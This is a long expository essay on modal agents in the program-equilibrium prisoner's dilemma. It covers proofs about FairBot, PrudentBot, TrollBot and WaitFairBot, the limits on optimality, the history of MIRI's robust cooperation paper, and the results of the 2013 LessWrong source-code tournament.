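PrudentBot needs a third party because of a theorem that Barasz and colleagues proved about agents of rank 0. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

The proof is short. Let X be the agent and φ(p) its formula. CooperateBot always cooperates, so

X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤).

FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so

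X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)).

By assumption, PA proves X(FB). The proof is verifiable in PA, so PA also proves □X(FB). PA therefore proves that □X(FB) is equivalent to ⊤, and the right-hand sides of the two lines are equivalent. So PA proves X(FB) ↔ X(CB), and since it proves X(FB), it proves X(CB).

If X provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with X, just as CooperateBot does. A rank-0 agent considers only what its opponent does against it, so it can't distinguish the two in this case.

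The theorem assumes that X provably cooperates with FairBot. If X cooperates but PA cannot prove it, FairBot defects and X gets 0, so the theorem covers every case in which a rank-0 agent and FairBot both cooperate. It also covers agents that refer to their own moves inside boxes, since those references can be removed without raising the rank.

### The program that runs the matches

Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that calculates in this way the moves two modal agents make against each other. It was important in the discovery of PrudentBot. According to LaVictoire's announcement of the work by Barasz and colleagues, the group found no better candidate than Masquerade until they had the program. Masquerade, an earlier agent by LaVictoire, met almost all of their requirements but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group also used the program to check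 matches between PrudentBots with different proof systems. The code is public, and LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as efficient.

It may seem surprising that such a program can exist, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. So no general method can predict what one arbitrary program will do when it reads another. Modal agents look even harder to predict, since a program that searched without limit for a nonexistent proof would never stop.

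Bárász and Herreshoff's program avoids the search. It works with the agents' formulas, and GL, unlike arithmetic, is *decidable*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether GL proves a given formula. *Modal combat* points out that using GL limits what the formulas can express, because they cannot include "for every number" or "for every agent". For instance, an agent that cooperated only with opponents it could prove unexploitable would need to refer to all possible agents, so the definition of a modal agent does not directly allow it.

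The calculation always ends. Every boxed statement is true at world 0, and if it becomes false it stays false, because the world where its content failed is below all later worlds. Each boxed statement can therefore change at most once along the chain of worlds. The values of the boxes at one world determine the moves at that world and the values of the boxes at the next, so if no box changes from one world to the next, none changes later. A calculation with B boxed statements therefore settles by world B.

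The same reasoning limits the running time. If X and the agents it relies on, directly or indirectly, number r, and Y and those it relies on number s, the program needs to consider at most r × s matches, with two moves in each. Two PrudentBots require four matches. The number of boxed statements and the work at each world both grow with the number of matches and the length of the formulas. The total time is therefore at most polynomial in the size of the two definitions, with each agent's formula written out only once.

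This improves on an early estimate. In the 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a coauthor said that searching for proofs is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, and that the Kripke method might be NP-hard too, though much faster in practice. A match between two modal agents avoids this difficulty because it needs only a single chain of worlds, whereas deciding formulas that still contain free letters can require checking many branching arrangements. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on games between programs that read each other's code, describes the Haskell algorithm as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

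Running a tournament between formulas is much easier than writing a program that acts like a modal agent when given arbitrary source code. The same coauthor expected a FairBot that actually searched through proofs to run out of time before finding the one it needed, and suggested two solutions. The organiser of a contest could accept formulas instead of programs and calculate the results centrally. Alternatively, each program could begin with a standard block of code that checks whether the opponent has the same block and, if so, reads the opponent's formula and works out the match on the chain. The second method partly brings back CliqueBot's problem, because the two programmers have to agree on the standard block in advance. But they don't have to agree on a strategy, and a FairBot and a PrudentBot written in this format would still cooperate.

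The calculation never uses the payoffs, so the game need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The Alignment Forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines a version of modal combat for other games, in which each player submits a modal agent and receives the payoff it earns.

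## Why no modal agent is best against every opponent

Against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot itself, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other three would. But no modal agent does at least as well as every rival against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues found it hard to weaken this requirement without making it so easy that bad agents meet it too.

| What "optimal" might mean | Can a modal agent achieve it? |
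|---|---|
| Scores at least as high as any program, against every program | No |
| Scores at least as high as any modal agent, against every modal agent | No |
| The same, but only against opponents of rank 0 | No |
| No other modal agent scores at least as high against every modal agent and higher against some | Yes, but every modal agent achieves it |
| Has the highest average score of any modal agent in a given population | Yes, but the winner depends on the population |
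| Does well against the opponents that are likely to arise | Unknown, because nobody has defined "likely to arise" formally |

### Opponents that punish particular agents

For any program X, there is a program Y that cooperates with everything except X. X gets at most 1 against Y, while every other program that defects gets 3. This holds even if X is DefectBot, since a copy of DefectBot with an extra comment in its code gets 3. Barasz and colleagues note that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code in this way. For example, in a population of programs that cooperate only with X, X scores highest however badly it is designed.

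Y compares texts, so it isn't a modal agent. Modal agents respond only to what is provable about behaviour, but they can punish each other too. Now suppose X and Y are modal agents, and that X cooperates with some third modal agent W while Y defects against it. For a large enough n, PA+n proves both moves. Let Z be the agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, a Z that looks for proofs of defection also cooperates with X and defects against Y.

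Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB).

Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 2, while DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1. A modal agent can get 3 by cooperating exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, but it defects against TrollBot. Any agent that gets more than 1 against TrollBot must cooperate with DefectBot, and so gets 0 against DefectBot when it could have got 1 by defecting. No agent therefore does as well as possible against both.

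A common weaker requirement is that an agent be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Every modal agent meets this requirement, so it cannot distinguish PrudentBot from CooperateBot. If X and Y behave differently, some Z cooperates with X and defects against Y, so X gets at least 2 from Z and Y gets at most 1. Some other agent does the reverse, so neither X nor Y does at least as well as the other against every opponent. The same problem arises in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent meant to act well in any computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

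### Opponents that consider only their own treatment

TrollBot bases its move on how its opponent treats a third agent, which seems unfair. Perhaps an agent could at least be best against opponents of rank 0, which base their moves only on how the other player acts toward them.

An example from a LessWrong reader also shows that no modal agent is best against every opponent. UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against UnfairBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it. An agent can match that score only if PA proves that it defects against UnfairBot, and it can get the best available score of 2 against FairBot only if PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot.

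No modal agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and also provably defect against UnfairBot. At world 0 of the chain used to compute modal agents' moves, every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against all opponents. If PA proves that the agent makes a move, the agent makes that move at every world, including world 0. The agent would therefore have to make different moves against FairBot and UnfairBot at world 0, which is impossible.

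Stronger proof systems don't remove the conflict. If FairBot and UnfairBot both used PA+100, their tests would ignore worlds 0 to 99, and both would cooperate with everyone at those worlds. At world 100, the first world their tests take into account, a modal agent would still have no basis for treating them differently.

### JustBot and the limits of the class

JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

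JB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The right-hand side is the same as in FairBot's definition, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot itself, whereas JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code and searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with that copy.

JustBot is easy to exploit. A program that cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else scores 2 against FairBot and 3 against JustBot. A modal agent cannot do this, because it has to treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. It therefore gets the same score against JustBot as against FairBot, which is at most 2 because FairBot is unexploitable.

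This matters if "optimal" means doing as well as any program could, but much less if modal agents are compared only with each other. No modal agent can score more than 2 against JustBot, and FairBot and PrudentBot both score 2.

### WaitFairBot

Some opponents defeat a modal agent simply by taking too long to reveal what they are. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents, WaitFairBot_K, with one for each number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with it. In symbols, writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row and W for WaitFairBot_K,

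W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

PA+K is consistent, so the first condition never changes the final answer, but it prevents weaker systems from proving that WaitFairBot_K cooperates. WaitFairBot_0 is the modified FairBot mentioned earlier, which fails to cooperate with the original FairBot.

On the chain of worlds, the first condition is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone in those worlds. The table shows FairBot's match with WaitFairBot_1, which is again written W.

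| World | ¬□□⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → FB(W)) | W(FB) | FB(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | D | C |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | true | false | D | D |
| 3 | true | false | D | D |

WaitFairBot_1's second condition doesn't apply to world 0 and requires FairBot to cooperate from world 1 on. But WaitFairBot_1 defects at world 0, so FairBot defects at world 1. The condition has therefore already failed by world 2, the first world where WaitFairBot_1 could cooperate, so both agents defect and get 1.

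A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2 disregards worlds 0 and 1, so it is still cooperating when WaitFairBot_1 starts to cooperate, and both get 2. The same FairBot does not cooperate with WaitFairBot_2. In general, a FairBot that uses PA+m cooperates with WaitFairBot_K exactly when m is greater than K. PrudentBot has the same problem as the original FairBot, and using a stronger system for its DefectBot test doesn't help, because its other test still uses PA.

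Barasz and colleagues state a general result. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They leave out the proof, which had grown too long for the section, and sketch it in a footnote. The chain gives a short argument:

1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its move settles, so there is a world n from which it always defects.
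2. Choose any K that is at least n. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K, exactly as DefectBot does.
3. X's move at a world depends only on lower worlds, so at world K it makes the same move as it would against DefectBot. It defects.
4. WaitFairBot_K's second condition requires X to cooperate at world K, so this condition is false at every later world, and WaitFairBot_K never cooperates with X.

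The footnote also sketches an argument that X ends up defecting against WaitFairBot_K, but this isn't always true. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. It ends up cooperating with WaitFairBot_K, because WaitFairBot_K eventually cooperates with CooperateBot, but it does so too late for WaitFairBot_K to cooperate in return, and gets 0. The claim in the main text still holds, since there is no mutual cooperation.

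CooperateBot gets 2 from every WaitFairBot because it always cooperates, but for the same reason it gets 0 against DefectBot. So no modal agent does as well as possible against DefectBot and all the WaitFairBots, even though these opponents all have rank 0 and none of them rewards being exploited.

WaitFairBot's name is a little misleading because, as printed, WaitFairBot_K defects against its own copy. Each copy's test requires the other to cooperate at world K, but both still defect there. Replacing K+1 with K in the first condition would fix this, and the argument above would still work.

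### Earlier results about Turing machines

Barasz and colleagues see a similarity to two older impossibility results. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) studied games between Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input. He proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, and that this remains true when only machines that optimise in the economic sense are considered. He attributed this to the fact that no machine can always determine whether a player is rational.

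Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, concluded that if both players' algorithms are common knowledge, an algorithm can act rationally on a natural subset of solvable games, provided that its opponents also use rational algorithms. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

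Anderlini's theorem is only partly similar to this result, since it concerns games in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, DefectBot always plays the correct strategy in his sense, because D is the better reply to either move. The dilemma between programs is hard because the choice of program affects the opponent's move. The outcome of any match between two modal agents can be calculated, so prediction isn't the main problem. TrollBot would punish PrudentBot even if both had perfect foresight. Canning's result is closer, because the best modal agent also depends on which opponents it will meet.

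### Is PrudentBot good enough?

Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot is still "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some agents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore predictions of what others will do, while others, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, depend on them in a meaningful way. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They wonder whether anyone can formalize this reasoning, and they list finding a natural definition of optimality for modal agents as an open problem.

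TrollBot, one of the awkward opponents, scores 2 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and another TrollBot. FairBot does at least as well against all five, and better against FairBot and PrudentBot. If successful agents multiply, TrollBots should die out wherever there are FairBots or PrudentBots, which supports the authors' guess.

Selection among modal agents would never remove JustBot, because it scores exactly what FairBot scores against every modal agent. JustBot does not harm PrudentBot, since the two cooperate. Only a program outside the class of modal agents could do better against JustBot.

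Dismissing TrollBot as a perverse opponent is least convincing when people write the opponents. The 2013 LessWrong contest, for example, included a relative of TrollBot called MamaBear among its sample programs. Opponents that aren't perverse can also cause trouble, since the standard PrudentBot defects even against a FairBot that uses PA+1.

Oesterheld tested PrudentBot against a cooperative program that Barasz and colleagues had not considered. The *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, so it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot's second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, so PrudentBot defects.

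With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot then averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.2, whereas cooperation would have given 2. Defection yields more than cooperation only if ε is above one half.

Oesterheld repairs PrudentBot by requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. Both also cooperate with FairBot and with a fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and those two cooperate with each other. This is good evidence that cooperation can be robust, because the programs came from different people and work in different ways. But the programmer has to choose θ before knowing ε, and the original PrudentBot failed to cooperate with a reasonable opponent that nobody had designed to punish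 it.

### Optimality with one agent and no opponent

MIRI's researchers later looked for optimality in an easier setting, where a single agent chooses an action and a formula called the *universe* determines the outcome. *Modal UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory in provability logic, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome being considered.

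No single theory is best on every problem, even if every problem is fair, meaning that the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent chose it. Given any theory T, one can build a fair problem that computes T's action, gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes that action, and gives the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one. T therefore does worse on this problem than an agent that always takes a different action.

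For any fair problem chosen in advance, modal UDT does as well as possible if it is then given a strong enough proof system. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a sharper version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any given theory T, provided that its proof system is sound and can prove which action T takes and what outcome T gets. Because of the order in which modal UDT searches, it either stops at T's action and outcome or has already stopped at something at least as good. Since its proof system is sound, it gets the outcome it has proved.

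Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the extra axioms need not be tailored to the problem. The consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is enough if n is large enough, because it then settles any given modal formula without sentence letters. The n required still depends on the problem, much as a FairBot needs a stronger system for each later WaitFairBot.

The theorem does not extend to modal combat because it requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's action. In modal combat, the outcome also depends on the opponent's move, which is determined by what is provable about the agent. The theorem therefore does not cover even an agent that faces either FairBot or UnfairBot. Patrick LaVictoire conjectured that some version of the theorem holds for *escalating* modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system with each search, when the universe depends on the agent's action and on a prediction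 made in a much stronger system. He expected the predictor to be right, and the agent to pick the best action given that the predictor was right.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. In the counterexample to the second part, one action yields 0 if the predictor has proved that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. The other action always yields 5. To prove that the first action yields 10, the agent would have to prove that the predictor's system is consistent, which its own weaker systems can't do. It therefore takes the second action and gets 5, while an agent that always takes the first action gets 10.

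Another post, *Third-person counterfactuals*, judges an agent by a formal account of what each of its possible actions would have led to. When that account assigns an outcome to every action, modal UDT is optimal by this standard, a result the post calls "rather trivial".

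## How the robust cooperation paper came to be written

The work behind *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* took about two years, including the three-week workshop of April 2013. The main history is MIRI's case study *Robust Cooperation*, which is based on conversations with many of the contributors. MIRI presents the paper there as one of the clearer examples of progress from research aimed at Friendly AI, so it had an interest in how the story was told. But much of the work took place in public on LessWrong, so readers can check the case study against the original posts and comments.

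### An agent with a halting oracle

MIRI's account begins in December 2011 with a post by Vladimir Slepnev, then a Google engineer in Zurich, on joint work with Vladimir Nesov, a computer science graduate student in Moscow. They wanted a formal model of updateless decision theory. In their model, the universe is a program, and the agent is a part of it that knows the entire program's code. The agent compares its actions by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get 1,000,000".

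In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes both boxes, then "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, and it may be provable. An agent that found this proof first might take both boxes because of it, and so make the statement true.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that blocks such proofs by following three steps. S is a formal system such as PA.

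1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action, find a payoff that S proves the action leads to. If an action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If S is sound, the agent never uses this step, because using it would make something S had proved false. The step prevents a sound S from proving incorrect payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the universe's code that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box yields 42. The two payoffs for one box contradict each other, so S would have proved that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, making S unsound. A sound S can therefore prove only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

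A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any program eventually stops. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof of any length exists. An earlier version without the oracle searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and Slepnev disliked that the limit was arbitrary.

Nesov explained in the comments that he had worked out the first step in April 2011, and that he saw what it could do with an oracle when Slepnev brought up oracles a few days before the post. Slepnev agreed with this account. MIRI calls the result arguably the first formal model of updateless decision theory, but adds that some researchers would say the first was *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which Slepnev posted in August 2010.

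### Agents as formulas

In February 2012, Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics graduate student at Stanford, rewrote the model without programs or oracles. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012), the agent is a formula of PA with blanks for the game and for the agent's position in it. The agents in the robust cooperation paper are also formulas and need no oracle.

Stiennon's agent also plays chicken. It then cooperates if PA proves that cooperating yields more than defecting, and otherwise defects. Stiennon proved that two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if PA+1 is consistent. The first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev thought the theorem was unnecessary, and Stiennon eventually posted a proof without it, in which PA proves that the two copies make the same move and hence that cooperating yields more.

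Another reader said the work was wrong because one line of the definition was not a proper formula of PA. Stiennon explained how to write it correctly, and Nesov objected that the verdict was too harsh for a small technical slip.

Both models handled an agent playing against a copy of itself. A comment on Slepnev's post called that case trivial with an oracle and games between different programs moderately difficult. Games with unequal payoffs seemed harder still.

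### Masquerade

Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, worked on the case where the programs differ. Encouraged by the two posts, he tried to formalise timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to the updateless theory. In the timeless theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in another agent's prediction. LaVictoire published his attempt on LessWrong in April 2012, under the user name orthonormal, in the third main part of his series "Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis".

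His first design works out how the opponent would treat CooperateBot and DefectBot, then plays the move of whichever would do better. It defects against its own copy because the copy defects against both simple agents, so cooperating appears to yield 0 and defecting 1. It can also go wrong in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box and finds it empty if the predictor understands the simple agents but not the more complicated agent that imitates them.

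LaVictoire made two changes. First, he had the agent check, before acting, that the opponent would treat it the same way as the simple agent it was about to imitate. Without this check, an opponent could cooperate with the simple agent and exploit the imitator. Second, he added simple agents that predict the opponent's move and respond by a fixed rule. The prisoner's dilemma has four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the predicted move, or do the opposite of it. The agent that matches the predicted move is in effect FairBot. LaVictoire thought of each rule as a deal offered to the opponent, with the prediction replacing negotiation.

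He later called the agent Masquerade and the simple agents its masks. Masquerade finds the mask that earns the most against its opponent, makes the check, and plays that mask's move. When it meets a copy of itself, the FairBot mask earns the most, so each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem seemed to imply that both would find one, and the post announced a "HUGE SUCCESS".

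### The flaw

Few of the people working on these theories responded. In July 2012, LaVictoire was in the San Francisco Bay Area for a rationality workshop and sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon, Paul Christiano and others to discuss his idea. They were positive enough for him to continue. Slepnev visited the area in August and showed him that the argument did not work. LaVictoire withdrew the result in *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* (orthonormal, 2012).

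The problem appears when Masquerade meets FairBot, because Masquerade must determine what FairBot does against DefectBot before choosing a mask. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires a stronger system than the one FairBot searches in. Masquerade therefore has to use such a system or wait until FairBot's search runs out. In either case, FairBot cannot prove what Masquerade will do, so it defects. Making FairBot stronger doesn't help, because Masquerade then has to be stronger as well.

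LaVictoire told a commenter that his informal reasoning had relied on conclusions that an outside observer can draw but the agents cannot. He had noticed this only when he tried to be more rigorous.

LaVictoire tried out repairs in the comments. In one, FairBot looks for proofs of the opponent's cooperation and of its defection at the same time, and copies whichever move it proves first. Two of these FairBots might prove mutual defection first, depending on the order in which they search proofs. Giving the search for cooperation a long head start fixed that problem, but FairBot also had to prove that there was no shorter proof of Masquerade's defection, and LaVictoire could not see how the same system could do that.

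### The repair

LaVictoire found a version that worked in September 2012 and posted it in *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*. He kept only the DefectBot and FairBot masks, because some of the others create matches that neither side can predict. AntiFairBot, one of the masks he dropped, defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. Its match with the ordinary FairBot settles only at world 2 on the chain of worlds, so proving both moves requires PA+2, but both agents search for proofs only in PA.

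He also had FairBot and Masquerade search for proofs in PA, then PA+1, PA+2 and so on, up to a fixed limit. At each level, the new FairBot looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that it defects, and stops when it finds either. It therefore defects against DefectBot because it has found a proof that DefectBot defects, so no agent has to wait for a long search to fail. PA+1 can prove that FairBot makes this move, and stronger systems can then prove which moves follow from it. Two FairBots still cooperate because each looks for a proof of cooperation first.

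The table shows how the repaired Masquerade chooses its move.

| Opponent | Payoff with the DefectBot mask | Payoff with the FairBot mask | Masquerade's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | D |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | D |
| The new FairBot | 1 | 2 | C |
| Masquerade | 1 | 2 | C |

According to orthonormal's proofs, PA+3 can prove that Masquerade and the new FairBot cooperate, and PA+4 can prove that two Masquerades cooperate. The original FairBot searches only for proofs in PA, which is too weak to prove what Masquerade will do, so they defect against each other.

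The new proof also had a gap. The commenter Wei Dai asked how PA+3 could rule out that FairBot had already found a proof of Masquerade's defection in a weaker system. LaVictoire admitted that this was a real problem, and Benja Fallenstein solved it with a proof by contradiction inside PA+3. If PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates but FairBot defects anyway, then a weaker system must have proved that Masquerade defects. PA+3 is then inconsistent, since it proves both moves. But it also follows that Masquerade does defect, so PA+3 cannot have proved that FairBot cooperates. PA+3 must therefore be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and this is the contradiction.

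### What LaVictoire had before the workshop

MIRI's history does not mention these comments, but they contain much of the later paper. LaVictoire posted a long proof that two agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever there is a proof that the other does. Fallenstein replied with a much shorter proof, which is essentially the paper's proof for two FairBots with different code. Participants in the discussion also established that FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other.

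Slepnev insisted that LaVictoire also needed a result about optimality. LaVictoire proposed a standard based on regret. A programmer has regret if, on learning who the opponent is, they wish they had added a special rule for that opponent alone. He allowed exceptions for an agent that lost to an opponent that punished it for how it treated a third party, and for an agent that ran out of time before finding a proof of cooperation.

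In October he noticed that Masquerade failed even this standard. His example was StupidBot, which cooperates whenever PA+4 can prove that its opponent cooperates with the new FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot, although a special rule would have let it exploit StupidBot safely. The paper's three main obstacles to optimality all have forerunners in this discussion. StupidBot is JustBot with a stronger proof system, and LaVictoire's two exceptions anticipate TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with DefectBot, and WaitFairBot, which delays its own cooperation.

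By then LaVictoire had also started drafting the paper. For his optimality standard, he considered only agents that check whether some PA+n proves a statement about how one agent treats another, and that never compare source code. This restriction is close to the later definition of a modal agent.

### Three weeks in April 2013

LaVictoire gave the other participants a tutorial on Masquerade early in the workshop. As they modified the agent, they arrived at modal agents. LaVictoire and Mihály Bárász, another Google engineer in Zurich, began to look for a mechanical way to check how such agents act toward one another. Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff eventually wrote the program that does this.

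Christiano devised PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. It can be seen as a much simpler version of Masquerade. Like Masquerade, it examines how the opponent treats DefectBot and requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate, but it has no FairBot mask and uses only two proof systems.

The workshop therefore produced the general theory, the program and the best agent, none of which LaVictoire had found in a year of working mostly alone. But he arrived with a draft, an agent that nearly met his requirements and a clear idea of where it failed, so the group already had a problem to work on. MIRI also chose this case as a good example, so it can't be used to judge how often workshops produce such results.

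MIRI's starting date also affects who gets credit. The central idea of the paper was more than two years old when the workshop began. FairBot originated in a program that Slepnev presented in 2010 under the name Cousin it. MIRI's main narrative leaves out this program, though a long footnote by Nesov mentions Slepnev's early solution to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Corrections and publication

LaVictoire added the workshop's results to his draft and posted it on LessWrong on 7 June 2013. One reader admired how fast MIRI was "churning out" papers, and another replied that these were write-ups of research that had gone on for a long time.

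At MIRI's September workshop, Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, found that the general result about WaitFairBot was harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought. Herreshoff tried to repair the proof, but it kept getting longer, so LaVictoire cut it from the paper.

In December, Fallenstein noticed that the paper had not properly shown that the moves of two modal agents depend only on their formulas. This gap was more serious, because the program by Bárász and Herreshoff works only from the formulas. Fallenstein also supplied the corrections.

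The program could not have revealed either gap, since it calculates individual matches and the gaps were in general proofs. People found them by working through the arguments line by line, as Slepnev and Dai had done with Masquerade. Even these readers missed a slip in the printed definition of WaitFairBot.

LaVictoire uploaded the revised paper to the public archive arXiv in January 2014, with his coauthors' consent. In May, MIRI announced in *New Paper* (2014) that a workshop at AAAI-14, that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had accepted a shortened version. The short paper covers FairBot, PrudentBot and the case for exploiting CooperateBot, but has no section on optimality.

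The long version lists its six authors alphabetically, while the short version puts LaVictoire first. Slepnev is not an author of either, but in the short version LaVictoire and colleagues credit him with the proof that two FairBots cooperate, which they took with his permission from an unpublished 2012 draft.

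## The 2013 LessWrong tournament with visible source code

Alex Mennen, a LessWrong user, ran a prisoner's dilemma contest between real programs on the site. Entries closed four weeks after LaVictoire posted the draft of the robust cooperation paper on LessWrong. Contestants discussed FairBot and PrudentBot in the comments, but the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

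### The rules

Each person or team submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, by noon Californian time on 5 July 2013. The function played once against every other entry. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It could use random numbers, clocks and parallel threads, but no input or output. The entry with the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, which another user had offered.

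A program did not receive its own source code, so it had to reconstruct that code by quining in order to run its opponent against itself. One reader suggested giving each program its own code too. Another objected that a program could then check whether someone had altered it and so detect some simulations, and Mennen kept the rule as it was.

The tournament used the same payoff matrix for C and D as the one used here. Any other result, such as a crash or a time-out, counted as "Other". A program that failed got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff it would have received if the program had defected. For example, a program that timed out against a defector got 0, and the defector got 1.

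Mennen chose these payoffs so that nobody would gain by stalling or by making an opponent stall. This works in terms of points, because defecting always earns one more than failing to answer, and an opponent that times out earns you no more than one that defects. But a reader noticed that the prize changed the incentives. If an opponent is going to defect anyway, making it time out leaves your score at 1 and cuts the opponent's from 1 to 0, which helps if you only care about finishing first.

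### One run and a hundred more

The tournament had 21 entries. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points out of a possible 60, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. Sy's program defected with probability 0.8, and the other two with probability 0.5.

A reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and posted the average scores. The rankings changed a good deal.

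| Entry | How it played | Official score | Average in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 0.8 | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent and checked its quining | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and watched for changes in code size | 34 (joint 4th) | 34.37 (4th) |
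| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 (joint 7th) | 37.08 (1st) |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.12, 26.10 and 26.06 |

A single run involved a good deal of luck. With these payoffs, a program gets 2 points for each opponent that cooperates with it, plus 1 point each time it defects. A program that chooses by coin toss defects in 10 of its 20 games on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so its own tosses typically move its total by a couple of points. Some of its opponents also play at random, and each additional one that cooperates adds 2 points. Only 3 points separated first place from third, and the three CooperateBots finished up to 4 points apart even though they behaved identically.

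The averages are much steadier but not exact, since the two coin-tossers played the same strategy and their averages differ by 0.45. Quinn's lead of 0.93 over selbram is about twice that, so it is probably real. The second place of rpglover64 was almost certainly luck, because its score fell from 38 to an average of 32.

When a tournament is run only once and only first place wins a prize, an erratic program can have a better chance of winning than a steady one with a slightly higher average score. BloodyShrimp suspected that this was why some people had submitted random players.

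### How four kinds of entry earned their points

Sy's program was expected to defect in about 16 of its 20 games. In the official run it defected in 19, cooperating only with selbram's entry. The chance of at least 19 defections is about 7%. Each defection added 1 point to her score, and each opponent's cooperation added 2. The remaining 20 points must therefore have come from ten opponents cooperating, compared with an average of about nine and a half in the rerun. Most of the 4 points by which Sy beat her own average came from her program's luck with its own moves.

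Many entries cooperated with a program that usually defects. Three of them were CooperateBots and some others were random, but selbram also pointed to a weakness in the simulators. A random opponent makes new choices each time it is run, so it can pass a simulator's test by luck and then defect in the actual game. For example, a simulator that runs a coin-tosser once and copies the result averages 1.5 points, because the copied move has no connection with the coin-tosser's real move. Always defecting against the coin-tosser would average 2.

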